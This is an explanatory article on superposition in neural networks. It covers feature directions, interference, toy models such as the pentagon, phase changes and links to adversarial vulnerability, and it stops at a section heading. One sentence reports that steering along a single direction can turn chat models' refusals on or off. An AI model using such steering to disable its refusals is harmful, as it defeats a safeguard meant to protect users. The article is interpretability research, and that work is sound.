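# Superposition: how neural networks store many features as overlapping directions, and how they represent continuous concepts

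## Features, directions and sums: the basic account

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training sets the weights, but nobody assigns meanings to the intermediate numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. This is difficult partly because a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, appears to distinguish millions of things, while a single layer has only thousands of numbers to represent them.

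In the standard account, called superposition, a network represents each property of the input as its own direction in the space of possible activations. These directions overlap slightly, and the network represents an input by adding together the directions for the properties that input has. Researchers first developed this account for properties that are either present or absent, such as whether a text is in French. Years, colours and days of the week take a range of values instead, and their representations inside networks often lie along curves or surfaces.

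### Activation vectors and directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers, one per neuron, that a layer computes for one input. A list of 4,096 numbers, a realistic size for a mid-sized language model, specifies a point in a space with 4,096 axes, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Each axis corresponds to one neuron. A direction in this space is an arrow of length one that starts at the origin. Most directions mix many neurons in fixed proportions rather than running along a single axis.

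We compare two vectors using their dot product, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. For (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. When both vectors have length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction vector of length one is how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

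With these pieces the basic account takes one line:

h = f1·w1 + f2·w2 + f3·w3 + …

Here h is the activation vector, each w is a feature direction, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero when the input lacks it. For a French question about dogs, the sum contains the directions for "is in French", "is a question" and "is about dogs", plus a few others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out this formula and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the claim behind it. Only the step from feature strengths to activation vector is a weighted sum. The paper points out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network may need many layers to detect sarcasm, for example.

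The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the most permissive definition, in which a feature is any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not some network computes it. Under this definition, the question of whether a given layer stores a given feature has an answer.

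The usual explanation for why networks store features as directions is that the next layer can read them easily. That layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Information in a more complicated format would take extra layers to decode. This explanation is plausible, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, still regard it as largely speculative. They also note that nobody can yet explain why some features are linear in a given layer and others are not.

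### Interference, with numbers

Suppose every feature direction has length one. To read feature 1, take the dot product of the activation vector with w1:

h·w1 = f1 + f2·(w2·w1) + f3·(w3·w1) + …

The leading term is the value we want. The remaining terms are interference from other active features whose directions overlap with w1. Perpendicular directions would not interfere, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If directions may overlap slightly, up to any fixed small cosine, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

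The directions can even be chosen at random. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64, which puts them within about one degree of perpendicular. If 100,000 features have random directions, and 20 features other than the one of interest are active at strength 1, each of those 20 shifts the readout up or down by roughly 1/64. Because these shifts partly cancel, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of active features, and comes to √20/64, or about 0.07. If the threshold for "present" is one half, an absent feature would need noise seven times the typical size to cross it, which practically never happens.

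With 400 other features active, the typical noise is √400/64, or about 0.31. The same threshold is now only 1.6 times the typical noise, so roughly one in eighteen absent features will read as present. Across 100,000 features, that produces about 5,500 false alarms, compared with 400 features that are actually present.

The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on the total of 100,000, which only affects how many chances there are for something to go wrong. The account therefore needs sparsity, the condition that any one input activates only a few of all the possible features. Language seems to meet this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects.

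The calculation describes the typical case. If all 20 overlaps happened to have the same sign, they would add up to 20/64, about 0.31 again, and a proof about how much a layer can hold has to allow for such cases. Trained networks need not use random directions, and they can also remove small interference after the sum. Small trained networks do this by adding a slightly negative offset and then applying ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

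### Principal components, probes and steering

In the example above the directions were known. In a trained network they are not, and researchers have several ways of looking for them.

Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the direction along which a large collection of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two components gives the two-dimensional picture that preserves the most variation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, applied the method to records of which month names occur in the same stretches of text, and the twelve months formed a circle. Because principal components are perpendicular to one another, there can be no more of them than dimensions, so the method cannot give each feature its own component when features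 outnumber dimensions.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property to look for, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …". The researcher records a layer's activation vector at the last word and does the same for many other sentences with singular and plural subjects. They then fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that exceeds a threshold when the subject is plural. If the sum also works on new sentences, the layer contains this information in a form that a linear readout can recover.

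A probe can find information in a network whether or not the network uses it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a hypothetical network with one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, another for blue circles and so on. A probe for "red" would succeed by summing the red neurons, even though no part of the network uses red as a separate feature.

Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. The researcher adds a vector to the activation vector while the network runs and watches the output. In the sentence about the keys, a vector steers toward the plural if adding it makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Sometimes the same direction can be used both to predict the network's behavior and to change it. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly released chat models, in which a single direction predicted whether the model would refuse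 a request, and adding or subtracting it turned refusal on or off.

A successful probe and a successful steering experiment therefore support different claims, though the literature often treats them as the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that some procedure can predict the feature from the activation vector better than a guess made without the vector. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. Most published probes support claims near the lowest level.

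### Three claims under one name

The basic account combines three ideas: features are directions, features add, and features outnumber dimensions. These ideas have different histories, and any one of them could be false even if another is true.

The idea that features are directions owes much of its appeal to word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language-processing program learns for each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", suggesting that a single direction leads from male to female. This well-known finding holds for only some analogies. According to Lee and colleagues, one widely used set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger test with a different choice of relations.

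The idea of adding vectors to represent several things at once is older. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed "tensor products" as a way for networks to hold structured information. To represent "Mary loves John", one multiplies every entry of a vector for Mary by every entry of a vector for the role of lover, does the same for John and the role of the beloved, and adds the results. Modell (2026) cites Smolensky in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* and uses "superposition" to mean adding vectors, whether or not they overlap. A layer with a thousand dimensions and ten features is in superposition by that definition, but not by the more common one from Elhage and colleagues, because ten features can fit in a thousand dimensions without overlapping.

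Neuroscientists have long considered the idea that a group of neurons might represent more things than it has neurons. Olah borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) with four shapes in four colours. A "local" code uses one neuron for each of the sixteen combinations. A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for shape and four for colour. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off switches have sixteen settings. The dense code therefore has more features than neurons, but its patterns can't be usefully added, as the rest of the basic account requires. If two objects with patterns 0011 and 0101 appear together, the combined pattern 0111 already stands for a different object.

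Elhage and colleagues describe a numerical scheme of the same kind, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. It rounds the first number down to one decimal place and uses the second to fill in the later digits, so 0.74 and 0.3 become 0.73. No weighted sum can recover the two numbers. Elhage and colleagues think trained networks are unlikely to use such schemes widely, partly because the rounding creates sharp jumps that are hard for a network to compute.

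The 2022 definition merged two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, conceded in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. One claim is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah regards linearity as the more fundamental of the two. Researchers can adapt most existing methods if some features turn out to need several dimensions, but they have to start again if features don't add.

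Later papers have drawn further distinctions. Garg and colleagues separate linear representation, which is the additive formula, from linear accessibility, which also requires that a weighted sum can read each feature back. The formula can hold even when accurate readout needs a more elaborate procedure. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but not the weak one, since its defender can always reply that the feature was not among the "some". Papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" nonetheless rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025, and many of them treat the hypothesis as a justification for linear methods. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the network, layer, feature and test data each time, and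 say whether they are claiming that the feature can be read or that the network uses it. That seems right, since there is no general answer to whether the hypothesis is true.

### What a polysemantic neuron shows

Researchers arrived at superposition by looking at single neurons and finding many they couldn't interpret. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

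If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature, as a two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose "is in French" has the direction (1, 0) and "is a question" has the direction (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and question to (−0.71, 0.71). A French statement now changes the activation of both neurons, and so does an English question, so both neurons are polysemantic.

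The two directions are still perpendicular, however, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A French question gives the activation vector (0, 1.41), whose dot product with either direction is 1, the correct strength, with no interference. Two dimensions have room for two perpendicular features, and rotating the directions back restores the original arrangement.

In some layers, the axes have no special status. If no nonlinear function acts on the entries one by one, one could rotate every vector, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have a network that behaves identically. A function such as ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons. Even then, neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity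 xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who tests x and y separately will find neurons that seem to mix two unrelated inputs, even though two dimensions are enough to represent x and y separately.

### Features that carry a value

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a text is in French, though some cases are mixed. A value-coding feature is a number that a weighted sum can recover, such as a coordinate, an angle or the year a song came out.

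The simplest way to store a number such as a year would be as a length along one direction, with later years further out. Networks often use a more complicated arrangement, which can be described as a representation manifold. In Modell's definition, a concept is a space of possible values, and the network assigns each value its own point in activation space so that a small change in the value moves the point only a little. The manifold is the set of all those points. Years form a line, so their manifold is a curve. Hours on a clock return to their starting point, so their manifold is a loop. Positions on a map have two coordinates, so their manifold is a sheet.

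A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number is enough to locate a point on it, and a sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two. Either can bend through many more dimensions of the space around it. In the additive formula, each concept now contributes the point on its manifold that matches its current value, instead of a strength times a fixed direction. The network still adds these contributions together. A present-or-absent feature is the special case in which the "manifold" has only two points, zero and w.

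Storing a value along a curve instead of a straight line can let a linear readout detect values in the middle of a range. Suppose a network stores a number v as a length along one direction, a. Any linear readout then rises or falls steadily as v grows, so it can't be positive near 3 and negative at both 1 and 5. Now let the network also store v² along a perpendicular direction, b. The points form a parabola, a one-dimensional curve that occupies two dimensions. If h is the activation vector, the readout 6·(h·a) − (h·b) − 8 equals 1 − (v − 3)², which is positive only when v is between 2 and 4. Modell proves more generally that the shape of a manifold determines which functions of the value a linear readout can recover.

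Olah's 2024 definition is stricter than Modell's in that it requires each point to keep its meaning when the network scales it up or down, so that length can express intensity. A loop centred on the origin can meet this requirement, with the angle giving the hour and the length giving how strongly the hour matters. A year stored purely as a length does not meet it, because scaling the vector would change the year. Olah also asks how to tell a true manifold from a few ordinary directions that happen to lie in a ring, and suggests checking how the network represents values between those directions. If it places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation.

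## A small network that stores five features in two dimensions

In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are, so it is hard to check whether the model has stored more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data in which each input number was a feature by definition. They then trained very small networks to pass those numbers through a narrower layer and recover them.

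The network had a two-dimensional layer and five features of differing importance, and how it stored them depended on how often they were active. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

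### The features, the network and the loss

Each input is a list of n numbers, x1 to xn, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is easier with p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. Each feature is active independently of the others, unlike words in real text.

The middle layer has m dimensions, fewer than n. The network computes

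h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column i is the feature direction wi. So h is the same sum of scaled directions as in the basic account. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction (this is what multiplying by Wᵀ does), adds a constant bi, the bias, and applies ReLU. For a single feature this gives

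x′i = ReLU(‖wi‖²·xi + the sum over other features j of (wi·wj)·xj + bi)

where ‖wi‖ is the length of wi. The network can choose the lengths as well as the angles. A length near one means that it has stored the feature, and a length near zero means that it has dropped it.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, averaged over many inputs:

L = the sum over features of Ii·(xi − x′i)²

The importance Ii represents how much a real network's predictions would worsen if it lost the feature. For example, a detector for floppy ears matters a good deal to a network that classifies dog breeds. The loss has no term for directions or overlap, so any arrangement that appears is one that reduces error.

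### Why a linear network drops features

Without the ReLU the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which gives the loss, for inputs that follow a bell curve, as roughly

L ≈ the sum of Ii·(1 − ‖wi‖²)² + the sum over pairs i ≠ j of Ij·(wi·wj)²

The left-hand part shrinks as the network stores more features. The right-hand part is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, whether positively or negatively.

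With two equally important features and one dimension, each feature's direction is just a number. If A and B are the squares of those two numbers, the loss is (1 − A)² + (1 − B)² + 2AB, which simplifies to 1 + (1 − A − B)². The loss can't fall below 1, and storing one feature perfectly while dropping the other (A = 1, B = 0) reaches that minimum. Storing both at full length in opposite directions gives a loss of 2. If one feature matters more, the network does best by keeping only that one.

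The same thing happens in larger networks. In an experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, the linear network stored only the five most important features, much as principal component analysis would. A network with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. This affected the less important features first, and the most important ones only at higher sparsity. The pattern was nearly identical with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

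### Two features in one dimension

We can still work out the smallest case with the ReLU by hand. Suppose two features are equally important and the layer has one dimension. An active feature has an average value of 1/2, and its square averages 1/3. Each feature is active with probability p, so its mean over all inputs is p/2 and its mean square is p/3.

One option is to store a single feature perfectly and always output the mean, p/2, for the other. The expected squared error is the variance of the dropped feature:

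cost of dropping = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with w1 = 1, w2 = −1 and no bias. Then h = x1 − x2, and the outputs are ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). If only the second feature is active, at 0.6, then h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is exactly right. Errors arise only when both are active. With values of 0.9 and 0.4, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so

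cost of sharing = p²/3

Sharing produces less error than dropping when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7 (about 57%). At p = 0.1, the error is 0.0033 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping, about nine times as much. If both features are always active, sharing produces four times as much error as dropping. Sharing works better for rare features because it causes error only when the two features coincide, while dropping a feature causes error every time that feature occurs.

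The threshold is lower when the extra feature is less important. If the other feature has importance 1 and the extra feature has importance I ≤ 1, the same calculation gives p < 4I/(2 + 5I). An extra feature with importance 0.1 is therefore worth storing only when p is below 0.16.

The change from dropping to sharing is abrupt. The best value of w2 is 0 just above the threshold and −1 just below it, because the two loss curves cross there. The lowest achievable loss changes continuously, but its slope jumps. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, their term for any discontinuous change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and the networks fell into regions with sharp borders, much as the calculation predicts.

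Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the biases, in a comment published alongside the paper. He found another solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be w1 = w2 = 1/√2. The layer then holds only the sum of the two features, and each output is their average. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and outputting its mean, so the threshold stays at 4/7. McGrath also found that some borders on the map are blurred because the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another.

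The threshold is nearly the same in a larger network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Superposition began when 1/p was about 1.7, close to the 7/4 (1.75) calculated for two features. This agreement makes sense because each pair of features stored in opposite directions can have its own dimension, where the two-feature calculation applies unchanged.

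### The pentagon

Five directions in a plane, spaced evenly, are 72 degrees apart. Each direction has two neighbours, with an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31, and two more distant directions, with an overlap of cos 144° = −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, and every direction has length one, the five readouts before the ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU sets the two large negative values to zero, so they add no error. The two neighbouring features still have false readings of 0.31 each.

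A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false readings, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, it reads a feature at full strength as 1 and its neighbours as 0. However, it reads weaker features too low. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0.

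A milder bias is a better compromise. With a squared length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.2, a feature at full strength still produces false readings of 0.17, but a strength of 0.5 now reads as 0.4, and only strengths below 0.17 read as zero. Averaged over all strengths, the total squared error when one feature is active is 0.064 with no bias, 0.032 with the full bias and 0.018 with the milder one. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained also have a slightly negative bias and directions somewhat longer than one.

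The loss comes from features with intermediate strengths. If every feature were either 0 or 1, lengthening the directions would restore the 1 and there would be no weaker values to lose. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses this binary version of the same network. It proves for several families of overlapping directions that a suitable bias leaves exactly the active features above zero, provided few enough are active.

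When too many features are active at once, different inputs can produce the same activation vector, and no bias can fix this. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both active at strength 1, with feature 2 lying between them. Their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 along feature 2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a similar example with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red, with red at one third and the others at zero, gets the same vector as a salmon pink, with red at full strength and the others at two thirds. Allowing at most two of the three to be active removes the ambiguity, but white and salmon then cannot be represented.

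Whether the pentagon is worth using therefore depends on how often features coincide. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss into separate terms for inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have none active, 20% have exactly one and only 2% have more. The term for no active features merely penalises positive biases, so for sparse features the term for one active feature largely settles the arrangement. For a feature at strength 1 it is

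L1 = the sum of Ii·(1 − ReLU(‖wi‖² + bi))² + the sum over pairs i ≠ j of Ij·ReLU(wi·wj + bj)²

This closely resembles the linear loss, except that the ReLU is now applied to each overlap. Negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and neither do positive ones small enough for the bias to cancel. If all stored features have length one and equal importance, and the biases are zero, the network only has to spread points over a sphere so that few of them are close together. This is a variant of the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves.

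For equally important features, the one-feature term also shows how much the bias improves the pentagon. Two opposite pairs handle four of the features perfectly and drop the fifth, which is the active one a fifth of the time, so their average error is about 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.067. A pentagon with unit lengths and no bias is hardly any better, with an error of 0.064, but the milder bias reduces this to 0.018. The pentagon does worse than the pairs when two or more features are active at once, because any two of its features interfere, while a feature in an opposite pair interferes only with its partner. At 80% sparsity, 26% of inputs have two or more of the five features active, and at 90% only 8% do, which fits the switch from pairs to pentagon between those two settings.

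Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one feature occurred while holding the other four at p = 0.05. When it occurred more often than the rest, the other features' directions moved away from its direction. When it occurred less often, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Training often failed to find the better arrangement because small weight adjustments rarely lead from one shape to the other, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

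### Fractions of a dimension

Nobody can draw the directions in a layer with 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues instead gave each feature a number, its dimensionality:

Di = ‖wi‖² / the sum over all features j of (ŵi·wj)²

Here ŵi is wi rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A stored feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has a dimensionality of 0. For a member of an opposite pair, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. For a corner of the pentagon, it gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), which is 1/2.5, or 2/5.

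They then trained networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions, over a wide range of sparsity. The sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions is roughly the number of stored features, and 30 divided by this sum is the number of dimensions per feature. This ratio fell as the features became sparser, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the network stored about 60 features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at particular fractions, each corresponding to a geometric arrangement of the feature directions.

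| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In every row, the dimensionality equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, offered an explanation in another comment on the paper. When the directions are evenly spread, a feature's dimensionality equals its leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra, and leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions the vectors span.

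A layer with 30 dimensions can contain triangles and pentagons because the network divides the space into small perpendicular parts and arranges a few features within each. For comparison, five electrons on a sphere form two triangular pyramids joined at the base. This solid splits into a triangle, where three features share two dimensions, and a perpendicular opposite pair, where two features share one. The trained networks therefore show clusters at dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, and none at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Features in different parts cannot interfere with each other, which limits how much interference can build up when several are active.

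Abrupt changes also occur during training. In a run where every feature ended up in an opposite pair, individual features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such small jumps.

### What the researchers expected to carry over

To Elhage and colleagues, the shapes seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly peculiar to this model. They were similarly unsure about the jumps during training. But they expected real networks to have superposition and a mixture of polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to one feature, and perhaps also a link between superposition and adversarial examples.

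Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research independently reproduced the main results. The Redwood group also found that the map of phases looked quite different when they replaced ReLU with other activation functions. A figure such as 4/7 therefore applies only to ReLU and to features spread evenly between 0 and 1. With other functions or distributions, there is still a trade-off between losing a feature whenever it occurs and confusing two features when they occur together.

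The expectation about neurons comes from a variant of the network with a ReLU added to its middle layer. The original has no ReLU there, so nothing ties features to individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, and p above about 0.5, each neuron in the variant held a single feature. With p at 0.04 or below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten pairs. In between, some neurons held one feature and others held several. The weakness of this variant is that the extra ReLU serves no useful purpose, and the network bypasses it when possible, so the researchers moved on to a network that has to compute absolute values.

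Real networks show a similar mixture. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a larger share of neurons is polysemantic in later layers than in early ones. Later layers detect features such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. The toy model predicts this trend, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes, so the trend is only suggestive evidence for the model.

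Superposition also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a nonzero weight between every pair of features, although the features are unconnected in the data. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe such weights as a central issue for researchers who want to move from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to understanding the network more broadly.

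### Attacks that use interference

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a truck with faint noise that makes a classifier report a car. The pentagon suggests how interference could make this easier. Before the bias and the ReLU, its readout for feature 1 is

x1 + 0.31·x2 − 0.81·x3 − 0.81·x4 + 0.31·x5

Suppose an attacker may change the input by a small length d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without overlap, the best attack changes only x1 and moves the readout by d. In the pentagon, the attacker can spread the change over all five inputs in proportion to their weights and move the readout by √2.5·d, or about 1.58d, where 2.5 is the number of features per dimension. An attacker can choose changes whose small contributions all add up, which rarely happens with ordinary inputs.

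Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. The usual method, which follows the slope of the loss, worked badly for very sparse features because a ReLU that outputs zero has no slope. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely following the number of features per dimension.

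Gorton and Lewis repeated the test and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. When they switched to an attack based on slopes, vulnerability still rose with superposition but dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, so it depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are. They also tested the reverse effect by training networks on attacked inputs to make them robust, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension.

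Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real network. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Since nobody can count the true features in such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary in simpler ways would also be easier to rebuild. They also found that a strong attack multiplied the number of active dictionary directions by 2.8 in the last layer they examined, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

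Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found a way to measure overlap directly in larger models. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector for each class, whose dot product with the activation vector is the score for that class. These class directions are known, so there is no need to search for them. They often outnumber the dimensions. For example, the standard ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions.

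The first experiment used an artificial task in which a linear network had to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer. An attack counted only if it left the true class unchanged. The best attack can be calculated exactly from the overlaps between directions. It changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points from the true class towards the wrong one. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

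The same experiment bears on why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Separately trained networks arranged their directions differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the altered pixels changed the score of every class and compared this with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the true class and the target class because those would have matched automatically. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer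 and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

The two-dimensional network is an extreme case because it classified poorly, with an accuracy of 59% against 89% for the ten-dimensional one. But a high correlation did not require a narrow layer. The researchers also trained transformers without one and increased weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights. The activations then varied mostly along 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

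These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. Attacks also succeeded on the ten-dimensional CIFAR-10 network, where overlaps between classes predicted little of their pattern, so some other weakness must have made them possible. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their main measurements cover only the class directions in the final layer. Extending them to earlier layers would require finding the features there first.

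## How many features a layer can store, read back and compute with

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how they are read out. The pentagon network recovered its features with weighted sums, an offset and a ReLU. A plain weighted sum does worse on the same activation vectors, while a procedure that searches for the simplest combination of features can do much better. The number also depends on whether the readout must work for every possible combination of active features or only for nearly all of them. For 100,000 features with 20 active at once, standard proofs require about 74,000 dimensions if it must work for every combination and about 2,700 if it must work for nearly all.

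### How many directions fit

Let d be the number of dimensions and n the number of features. Random directions give an easy estimate of how many will fit. In a proof that Garg and colleagues include, every entry of every vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip. The chance that the cosine between two such vectors exceeds a tolerance t, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is at most n²·exp(−dt²/2). While this is below one, at least one arrangement has no such pair. So d dimensions have room for at least

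n = exp(dt²/4)

directions. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions, nearly seven per dimension. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the figure, giving 780 million. Doubling the tolerance raises it to the fourth power, about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Some overlap is unavoidable once n exceeds d. Shi and colleagues give the classical argument. Write the cosines between all n directions in an n-by-n table, with ones on the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions) add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal. It is then n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives

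sum of squared overlaps ≥ n(n − d)/d

For the pentagon, this minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and its squared overlaps add up to exactly that. With 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least 0.0153 in absolute value. Random directions typically have 0.0156, so a trained network can reduce the average overlap between its features only slightly below chance, though training can still determine which features overlap.

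A guaranteed readout has to allow for overlaps that all have the same sign. If k features are active at strengths of at most 1, and no cosine exceeds t, the interference is at most kt. To keep it below 0.5 with 20 active features, t must be 0.025, and the formula then gives about 74,000 dimensions for 100,000 features and about 118,000 for 100 million. The width needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total.

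### What different readouts can recover

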